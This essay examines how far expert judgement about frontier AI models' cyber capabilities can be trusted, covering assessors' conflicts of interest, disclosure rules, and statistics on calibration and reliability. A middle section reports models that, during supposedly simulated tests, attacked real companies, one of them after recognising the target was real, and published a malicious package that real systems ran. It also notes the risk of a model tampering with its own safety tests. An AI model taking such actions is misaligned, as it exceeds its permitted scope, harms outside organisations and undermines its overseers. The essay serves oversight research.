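IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a common format for reporting the risks of developers' internal use of their models. The format is designed to satisfy three regulatory frameworks, including the EU Code, and covers safeguards and the risks that remain. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about safeguards for internal use, so such a report would be a natural place for OpenAI to set out what its experts had examined before concluding that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

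California's SB 53 relies on disclosure and does not require an independent audit. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far third parties were involved. These requirements apply whether a verdict is based on expert opinion or on scores. But a developer can apparently comply without saying how many experts it consulted, how long they worked or whether they agreed.

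The law also lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These explanations help readers distinguish commercial secrets from security risks, but they don't help with facts that nobody recorded, because the developer has nothing to redact.

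## Who the judges work for and what they stand to gain

Readers have to take most expert judgements on trust, and nearly all the experts outside the government institutes work for the developer or for a company it pays. OpenAI's own staff supervised the tests that put Astra over the Critical threshold, and Anthropic's own researchers made the case for withholding Mythos Preview. Both groups had reasons to prefer a low verdict and reasons to prefer a high one.

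### Reasons to want a low verdict

A verdict of high risk can delay a launch until safeguards are ready, which cost money and obstruct some legitimate users. Employees who own shares in the company have a personal financial stake in the verdict, since a rival that releases first may take the company's customers. A staff red teamer who raises a late doubt also has to face colleagues who have spent months on the model.

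A contractor wants the developer to hire it again. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company states that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline. The rule stops a developer from buying a reassuring report outright, but the assessor still has an interest in the next contract. If a developer rehires an assessor after each job with probability r, the assessor can expect

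r / (1 − r)

further jobs. That is nine jobs if r is 0.9 and four if r is 0.8. A report that makes rehiring ten percentage points less likely therefore costs the assessor five future jobs, although its fee for the current one stays the same. These numbers are invented, and an assessor also risks its future business if it misses a danger that later becomes obvious.

### Reasons to want a high verdict

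A company that says its model is dangerously capable is also saying that the model is powerful, which may attract customers and investors. The company's red team has little to show for weeks of work if it finds nothing, but finding a zero-day in a major browser earns it credit with colleagues and other security researchers. A high-risk verdict may also bring the team more staff and more influence over releases.

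Security companies can profit from alarm about AI. Reuters' *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn* (2026) reported that investors had put large sums into startups building defences against AI-driven attacks. Armadin had just raised $255.5 million. One of its new investors, Redpoint, had also invested in Irregular, which helps developers judge how dangerous their models are. A report from Irregular that a model is dangerous could therefore benefit Armadin, another company in Redpoint's portfolio.

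### Were the 2026 warnings marketing?

Some critics had already described Anthropic's disclosure of the GTG-1002 campaign as marketing or an attempt at regulatory capture. That suspicion applies at least as well to the 2026 warnings about Mythos Preview and Astra, because they drew attention to the companies' newest models. Restricting access to Mythos Preview could have made it more desirable, and OpenAI declared Astra Critical only two days before its launch.

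Both companies also made sacrifices when they issued the warnings. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. These sacrifices are weak evidence of sincerity, because the companies may have gained more from the attention than they lost from the delay. A better answer to the critics is that outsiders could confirm some of the findings, such as the OpenBSD flaw and Mythos Preview's skill at long attacks, regardless of Anthropic's motives.

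Motives could have mattered more where people had to interpret the results, as when OpenAI generalized from two hardened systems to "many", or when Anthropic's researchers extrapolated from 198 reviewed reports. A wish for publicity could have influenced either step. The evidence shows that the companies had this motive, but not that they acted on it.

### Irregular's position

Irregular, founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, has incentives in both directions. By late 2025 it had tested several generations of models for Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its post *A Frontier Fortnight*. Its SOLVE scale rated the difficulty of Anthropic's challenges, and OpenAI cited its network simulations. In the same post, Irregular called itself a "trusted partner in multiple frontier model releases" and thanked the developers for their partnership. An assessor that promotes itself through its role in releases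 has a reason to want developers to include it in future ones, although companies often advertise their customers.

Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million and had reached "millions" in annual revenue. According to Calcalist, the money came in two rounds, starting with $30 million from Sequoia. *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) cites a source close to the deal who put the company's value at $450 million. A year later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported a new round, not yet final, that would more than triple that valuation. Thrive Capital, also a large investor in OpenAI, was one of the two firms leading the round. Investors who accept a valuation this high expect a lot of growth, and only a few companies build the models that Irregular specialises in testing.

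Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, told Globes that the company was also helping developers train their models to be safer. If the same staff later test those models, they will partly be judging their own work. Accounting firms have a similar conflict when they audit a company they also advise. Nevo did not say which models he meant or whether separate teams do the training and the testing.

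OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, though it does not say whether Irregular signed these exact terms. Under these terms, the assessor's results and the agreement itself are OpenAI's confidential information. An assessor may publish for non-commercial purposes if OpenAI approves the text in writing. OpenAI says it reviews such texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names Irregular's GPT-5 report as one it reviewed before publication. One excerpt exempts non-commercial publications based on the publicly available version of a model. An assessor with that clause could repeat its tests after the launch and publish the results, but the developer would already have decided to release the model.

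Outside assessors can sometimes publish much of their work. According to Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), Pattern Labs posted its full evaluation of the Claude 4 models in July 2025, including the finding that the models had trouble keeping to long plans when they met unexpected obstacles. But a developer would have little reason to suppress a finding that its model has limits as an attacker. A better test of an assessor's freedom would be a published report in which the assessor rated a model more dangerous than the developer did.

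None of Irregular's reports on the models discussed so far did this, and its results for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra pointed to less danger than OpenAI's verdicts did. A contractor that wanted to exaggerate danger would probably have reported more of it. But one afraid of alarming its customers might have reported much the same results, and so might an honest one that saw the models fail. Irregular's record therefore does not show whether its commercial interests affected its conclusions.

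### Real break-ins during Irregular's tests

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that used Irregular's environments. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

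In four of the runs, Irregular's fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, so it attacked the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued after recognising that the company was real.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions, which mentioned a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name in Python's public package registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's systems. In the remaining run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

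OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website with the same name as Irregular's fictional target. Meta disclosed a similar breach in August. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Irregular then said that all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July.

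Irregular had been less open earlier. On 7 August it declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. A week later, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traced the problem to a single test scenario, although Anthropic had reported a different scenario for each of its three incidents. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's confirmation came five weeks after the post. The post gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, complained of "marketing spin" and said that an outside reader could not disprove anything in the post.

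Irregular had a commercial reason to make the incidents look few and to let its customers speak about them first. Confidentiality terms like OpenAI's might also have limited what the company could disclose.

### What the break-ins reveal about the tests

Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections before the tests, monitored the logs as they came in, and read the transcripts more thoroughly. The earliest incident happened in April, but neither company noticed the problem until July.

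The delay matters for expert judgement because testers learn why a model succeeded or failed partly by reading its transcripts. Irregular explained that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, in logs already full of deliberate attacks. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, was unimpressed and told The Record that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". If staff at both companies missed attacks on real organisations, they could also have missed subtler signs of what the models could do.

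None of this shows that a verdict was wrong. Six runs would barely change a success rate calculated from thousands, and Irregular's findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early Codex models came months before the first known incident. The break-ins also don't reveal much about the models' skill. The head of one AI security startup compared them with what state-backed hackers do after months of planning, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*. But Anthropic described weak passwords and other basic techniques, though the fake package took more persistence.

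The incidents also show how widely one contractor's mistake can spread. A blind spot in Irregular's tasks could likewise affect several developers' verdicts at once. If two companies both rate their models below a threshold, their ratings are less reassuring if they relied on the same tests.

### Testing against the clock

Irregular says it usually has about 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more on several models. That helps explain why it had no time to experiment with compaction when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Short deadlines tend to make models look less dangerous, so a developer should give less weight to a model's failures in a rushed test.

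Time pressure also led Anthropic to use Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems, according to the model's system card. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could tamper with these tests, but considered the risk small because its training was unlikely to produce such goals and it had found no evidence of them. This reasoning is partly circular if staff also used the model to help with the tests that looked for harmful goals.

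An ordinary error is more likely than sabotage. Anthropic warned that busy staff may accept code changes they do not fully understand. A mistake in a scoring program could then lower a model's score and mislead the experts who read the results. Anthropic tested several versions of the model during training and counted all their scores in its final assessment. This guards against an unusually weak version but not against a faulty test. A red teamer who attacks a real target by hand can expose this kind of error if they do not rely on the model to summarise what happened.

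The card shows that the people responsible for the verdict were short of time and relied on the model they were judging. Anthropic does not report that the model's help changed any result.

### Remedies and the pressures they remove

The proposed remedies deal with different conflicts.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Internal critique team | Assessors' attachment to their own conclusions | Shares, launch dates, loyalty to the employer |
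| Government institute | Need for fees and repeat contracts | Dependence on developers for early access; political pressure |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer's control over what outsiders see | Friendship with staff; dependence on whoever pays |
| Auditor required by law | Developer's freedom to avoid outside review | Auditor's wish to be chosen again |
| Payment through a third party | Fear of losing a customer | Assessors' investments and other business |

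Anthropic's internal critique team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the report on Opus 4.6. The team can catch weak reasoning before the chief executive decides, but its members work for the same company as the people they criticise.

The UK's AI Security Institute does not need developers' fees, but it also had trouble containing the models it tested. In July 2026, models in its cyber ranges went beyond the permitted targets 19 times, including twice by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. The Institute had deliberately given the models internet access without explaining how they could use it. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The Record noted that the Institute had named the models, counted the incidents and promised an independent review, while Irregular had published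 no comparable details. The Institute may have found it easier to be open because it has no customers to protect, but one comparison is not enough to prove this.

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer and can see evidence that it would not publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic had written in July that it was discussing a narrower arrangement with METR, in which METR would review the three incidents with access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. The independence of embedded evaluators will depend on who pays them and whether they can publish a disagreement without the developer's approval.

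A legal duty to use outside assessors would prevent a developer from avoiding review altogether. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are asked to use outside assessors, with exceptions, while California's SB 53 does not require an audit. An auditor chosen by the developer would still have a reason to please it.

Paying assessors through a third party would address that problem. Developers could pay into a common fund whose managers would assign the assessors, so an assessor would not lose its next job for writing an unwelcome report. The managers would have to check for other conflicts of interest, such as investors who also own security companies. They would also have few qualified assessors to choose from, and would need to keep one company from testing everyone's models.

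OpenAI could help show how much payment matters by disclosing which of its assessors take money and which decline it. If the two groups tested the same models under similar conditions and the paid assessors consistently reported less danger, that would be evidence that payment affects their conclusions.

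## Is expert judgement a sound measurement of cyber capability?

An expert with nothing to gain from a verdict can still be wrong about a model. A measurement is valid if it captures what its users want to know, and reliable if repeating it gives the same result. An expert is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the claims they make with 90% confidence turn out to be true. Developers have published almost nothing that tests their red teamers in these ways. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related work, such as ratings of software flaws, forecasts of AI-assisted attacks, and a trial that compared programmers' beliefs about AI with their actual working times.

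### What experts see that scores miss

A score records whether a model finished a task, but an expert who watches the model work can also see why it failed. The reason matters because some obstacles are easy for an attacker to remove, so two models that both score zero can pose quite different risks. If a model stops because it lost track of an earlier result, better software around it may solve the problem within days. But if it cannot distinguish a promising flaw from a useless one, as OpenAI concluded about GPT-5.5, the attacker has to supply that judgement or wait for a better model.

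Experts can also notice abilities that no test covers. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A security expert who finds a model unusually good at something may likewise be responding to real cues before anyone has built a test for that ability. For example, Anthropic's researchers noticed Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits weeks before harder benchmarks confirmed it.

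Experience with real networks also helps experts distinguish an exercise from a real operation, because they know how defenders respond to alarms and which protections a real product has. For example, OpenAI's experts noticed that the browser they had first given Astra lacked some of the usual protections. The exploit's success did not show that these were missing.

The alternative to expert judgement is a formula that turns test scores into a verdict, but cyber risk verdicts lack most of what such a formula needs. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which mechanical predictions beat human judgement in 63, did about equally well in 65 and lost in 8. They also say that a formula needs the right variables, an outcome that people can measure reliably, a body of similar past cases, enough benefit to justify the effort, and conditions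 that will not soon make it obsolete. There is no set of past AI-enabled catastrophes from which to derive a formula for cyber risk, and models outgrow the tests within months. For now somebody has to judge, and people who have worked with a model know things about it that cannot be learned from its scores.

### The case for keeping judgement out of the score

Irregular supplies developers with expert assessments but tries to keep opinion out of its scoring. In a post on its evaluation platform, it warns against "situations where resolving a specific evaluation run depends on human or expert judgment", because such judgment makes the raw results subjective. Many of its tests instead count a run as a success when the flag appears in the model's commands or output.

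The post also points out that models often mention the correct technique and then abandon it for another. Experts reading the same transcript might disagree about whether to give credit for the idea, but they cannot disagree about whether the flag appeared.

Irregular's rule covers single runs rather than conclusions about a whole model, so the company does not contradict itself when it publishes a "qualitative assessment". But if expert opinion is too subjective to settle whether a model solved one puzzle, it is hard to see why it should settle whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The best reply is that evaluators have to rely on judgement about catastrophe because, unlike the puzzle, it has no flag to check for, but this does not show that their judgement is accurate.

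The rule is also harder to follow than it looks, because someone has to decide whether to count a flag that the model reached by an unintended route. Both OpenAI and Google had to make this decision.

### Validity: "could not do it with me"

A red teamer's report that a model failed covers one person's attempts with certain tools over a few hours or days, but the verdict is about attackers who may have more time, different skills and better software.

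Experts may simply have tried too few times. If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would still produce such a run of failures 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Suppose an expert makes five independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as 45%, the upper limit at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45).

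A much lower rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. In a second illustrative example, the model succeeds on 5% of attempts. Over 30 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79

or 79%. Yet the same model would fail all five of the expert's attempts about 77% of the time (0.95^5). The expert could honestly report that it never worked, and an attacker with 30 attempts would still probably succeed. To rule out a 5% success rate at 95% confidence, the expert would need 59 failures in a row, which would take about two months at one attempt a day.

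Real attempts are rarely independent. An expert who repeats one approach learns little about others, however often it fails. But an expert who understands why the attempts failed may see that every further attempt would meet the same obstacle. A few attempts can then be more informative than the formula implies. This is an advantage of expert judgement, provided the expert has identified the obstacle correctly.

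Attackers may also prepare the model better than red teamers do. David Slater, a co-founder of the security startup Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that current tests are "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. He said his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks through additional training and human expertise. Armadin has a commercial interest in this claim, and beating benchmarks doesn't prove that the agents could break into a company. But if a few weeks of preparation can change a model's results that much, a few sessions with the unmodified model are weak evidence of what a well-funded group could do with it. The framework behind the GTG-1002 campaign had already suggested this.

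Experts can overestimate a model for a similar reason. When a specialist guides a model to a working exploit, the result depends on the specialist's skill as well as the model's, and a novice with the same model might fail. The specialist's success is therefore weak evidence of what unskilled attackers could do. One expert's failure with a model is also weak evidence about other skilled attackers.

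Experts may also answer a different question from the one in the safety framework. Kahneman and Klein describe attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. In their example, people hear that a student read fluently at four and predict equally impressive university grades, although early reading is a poor guide to grades. A red teamer asked whether a model would make catastrophic attacks more likely might instead judge whether it impressed them, or whether it could do their job. Those questions are easier to answer after a week with the model, but no developer's threshold includes them.

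### Reliability: would another expert agree?

The developers' reports do not describe two red teams separately judging the same model and then comparing their conclusions. The best evidence on whether security experts agree comes from a more routine task, rating the severity of software flaws.

Companies commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. The evaluator chooses values for eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can exploit the vulnerability over a network and whether a victim has to act first. A formula turns these values into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into a category from "none" to "critical". Under the system's guidance, the score should not depend on who does the rating.

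Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate a selection of flaws. They chose inconsistent values for three of the metrics, even on two of the most widespread types of flaw. One type lets a program write outside the memory reserved for it, and the other lets an attacker run code in a visitor's web browser.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings from before. That figure counts people, not ratings. The study design allowed for four flaws per person, so if each rating changed independently, a change in about one rating in four would be enough to produce it:

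1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 0.68

Even so, a reviewer who changes one severity rating in four without new information is a poor measuring instrument.

Wunder and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies. Holm and Afridi found that 38% of their participants' evaluations differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database. Allodi and colleagues found that security experts and security students were more accurate than computer science students, but still gave a broad range of scores. In Wunder and colleagues' own study, problems with the metrics affected whether evaluations were correct more than the evaluator's experience did. If the same is true of red teaming, clearer questions would improve reliability more than hiring people with more experience.

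The comparison with red teaming is imperfect. Red teamers may spend days with a model, whereas a CVSS rating takes about five minutes on average, and 30% of the participants had never read the documentation. But CVSS evaluators answer a narrow question using written guidance and a fixed formula, and no developer has shown that its red teamers had anything similar. Anthropic's contractors matched Mythos Preview's severity ratings much more closely, but the reports they rated had been selected for their severity.

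Inconsistent ratings can still be useful. In the same survey, 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% considered it useful. A company with thousands of flaws to fix can tolerate some errors in the order it fixes them, but a developer deciding whether to release one model cannot rely on errors averaging out.

Experts disagree even more when they have to estimate how much AI helps attackers. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a small group of experts considered a criminal gang that had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. For each of five Cybench challenges, they estimated the gang's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that challenge but none harder. The average estimate was 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve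 the hardest challenges, but the researchers reported a "large divergence in opinion".

They also excluded two experts who had misread the question, but confirmed the misreading only in conversations after the workshop. Without those conversations, the misunderstanding would have looked like a difference of opinion about AI. A developer that collects only its red teamers' conclusions could easily make this mistake.

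*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger exercise from later that year, in which nine experts estimated ten features of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. This may be partly because a quantity has no upper limit, while a probability cannot exceed 1. Even so, the results suggest that expert opinion is least reliable for the most capable models, and developers now depend on it most when assessing those models.

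Even a high rate of agreement may mean little when most verdicts are the same. As an illustrative example, suppose that two teams each assess ten models, and that each team rates one model "above" the threshold, but not the same one. They agree on 8 of the 10. If they had handed out their ratings at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

or 82% on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is

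(0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11

so the teams did no better than chance. They agreed on 80% of the models without agreeing on a single dangerous one. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate of kappa, but a developer assesses only a handful of models a year, so it will rarely have more.

### Calibration: are experts right as often as they are sure?

Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. People tend to feel confident when their evidence is consistent, even if it is weak or repeats itself. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. A red teamer who watches a model fail at ten similar tasks also has consistent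 evidence, although the ten failures may have a single cause.

The clearest evidence on expert judgement of AI comes from a trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were even further off. Economists forecast a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts forecast 38%.

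The programmers knew their projects well and had just done the work, yet they got even the direction of the effect wrong. One likely reason is that they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. A red teamer has the same problem when estimating how long an exploit would have taken without the model.

The trial does not show that security experts misjudge models to the same degree, because it had few participants and measured working speed rather than the ability to complete an attack. The programmers overestimated AI, so if red teamers make the same mistake, they will exaggerate how much a model helps attackers.

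The 19% figure is also out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. In February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits it was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR called the data unreliable because some programmers had declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI speeds up most. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026, but does not think the trial shows by how much.

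The follow-up makes the programmers look less wrong about the direction of change, but it does not make self-reports reliable. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could find public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively thinks that knowing about the earlier trial made them more cautious, which would mean that feedback improves calibration.

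The nine cyber experts gave a range with each estimate. A well-calibrated expert who is far from the group's average should usually give a wider range, because the disagreement is a sign that they might be wrong. Murray, Quarks and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The results ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts evidently took disagreement into account and others hardly did. This is only indirect evidence about calibration, since all nine could be far from the truth.

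How much an expert's reassurance should count depends on how often experts give it wrongly. In another illustrative example, experts say "below" 90% of the time when a model is below the threshold and 40% of the time when it is above. If the odds are even before they report, the chance that the model is above the threshold after they say "below" is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

or 31%. The report has reduced the risk, but hardly to a level that rules anything out. If the same experts say "above", the chance rises to about 86%, so their alarm moves the odds further than their reassurance does.

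If five such experts work independently and all say "below", the chance falls to less than 2%. But if they share the same tools and assumptions, they may all miss the same ability. The chance could then stay close to 31%, so five matching verdicts may be little better evidence than one.

### When expert intuition earns trust

Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders, but they agreed that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The situation must contain valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses often work under both conditions, but people who predict share prices or distant political events do not.

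Some of a red teamer's work meets these conditions well. Someone who writes exploits finds out within minutes or hours whether an idea works, and after years of practice may recognise which crashes an attacker could use. Their opinion that a particular flaw is exploitable, or that a model failed to make use of a good lead, deserves considerable trust.

The experts' opinion that a model will not lead to catastrophic attacks deserves much less trust. Such attacks are rare and may come long after the verdict, and outsiders may never learn which model the attackers used. If a developer adds safeguards after a high verdict and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards worked or the verdict was wrong. Frequent model releases also make it harder for experts to learn from experience, because a weakness they have learned to expect may disappear in the next model.

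Kahneman and Klein call this mixture "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Both experts and observers struggle to tell where the skill ends, so a red teamer's success at breaking browsers can make their forecast about criminals seem more credible than it is.

Expertise does help with one part of the broader judgement, noticing when a model does something new. Klein regards the ability to notice that a situation is unfamiliar as a mark of a true expert. A red teamer who reports that a model did something no earlier model had done is comparing it with cases they know. Their report is a good reason to investigate, even if they cannot say how dangerous the new ability is.

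### What would improve it, and at what cost

The easiest improvement is to have experts make predictions before they test. Each red teamer would write down how likely they think the model is to complete each task. Over several models, the developer could check whether tasks they rated 80% likely were completed about 80% of the time. METR could measure its programmers' error because it had collected their forecasts first. Making the predictions would take each expert perhaps an hour or two per model, though a useful record needs dozens of predictions, and some experts may dislike the results.

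Klein's "premortem" method takes even less time. The team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously, and each member spends two minutes writing down the reasons. Before settling on a verdict of low risk, red teamers could imagine that attackers had used the model in a major attack and explain what the tests had missed. The method makes it easier to raise doubts that people tend to keep to themselves once an organisation has committed to a plan. But it doesn't measure anything, and would not show whether the doubts were justified.

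Both studies of cyber experts used a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first make their own estimates, then discuss the reasons with a facilitator, and finally revise their estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. Experts do not have to reach a consensus, because the organisers combine the final answers mathematically. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the way the procedure asks for estimates also helps reduce overconfidence.

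The short version, a two-hour workshop with 15 minutes per challenge, cost $200 for each expert who accepted payment. The longer one asked each expert for up to 50 estimates per round and took weeks or months. The organisers approached 43 experts and recruited nine. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. That is too long for a testing company that has two or three days with a model. Having two red teamers write separate conclusions would be quicker, but would roughly double the expert hours.

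Test questions with known answers would check experts' calibration directly. In a method named after the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts answer questions from their field when the organisers know the answers but the experts do not. For each question, the experts give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow. If an expert's ranges miss the answer on five out of ten questions, the expert is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss five or more only about 0.2% of the time.

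Lorenz and Fritz applied a similar test to panels of AI models playing cyber experts. They hid one result from a table of cyber benchmark scores and had the panel estimate it from the rest. Estimates from the two leading models they used were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. But the panellists' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so estimates can be accurate even when the stated uncertainty is unreliable.

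Developers could put the same kind of question to red teamers, using results they have not yet published. Each round would require new questions and staff time to write and check them. Even a well-funded test would be limited, because someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still predict attacks poorly. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat passing the test as necessary, but not sufficient, for trusting a judge on questions nobody can check.

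Uplift trials come closest to measuring what the thresholds describe. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model and compare what they achieve, so nobody has to guess how they would have done without it. These trials are expensive. METR's first trial involved 246 tasks of about two hours each at $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000 in pay alone, and the confidence interval for the slowdown it measured still ran from 2% to 39%. A cyber trial would probably cost more. If 40 specialists each spent 20 hours on a simulated attack at an assumed $300 an hour, their pay would come to $240,000, before the cost of building the network and running the model.

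Recruiting may be an even bigger problem, as METR's second trial showed. Specialists who rely on AI may refuse to work without it, and the most capable state-backed hackers will not volunteer. Shorter trials with higher pay would reduce refusals, as would giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Some participants would also need a model without safeguards, so researchers would have to vet them and keep the work away from real targets.

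A trial that takes months cannot inform every release, but an annual trial could test how far to trust expert judgement between trials. Red teamers could predict beforehand how much the model will help each group of participants. Developers would have some reason to rely on the red teamers' judgement of the next few models if these predictions were close to the results, but would know not to base a verdict on that judgement if the predictions were as far off as those of METR's programmers.
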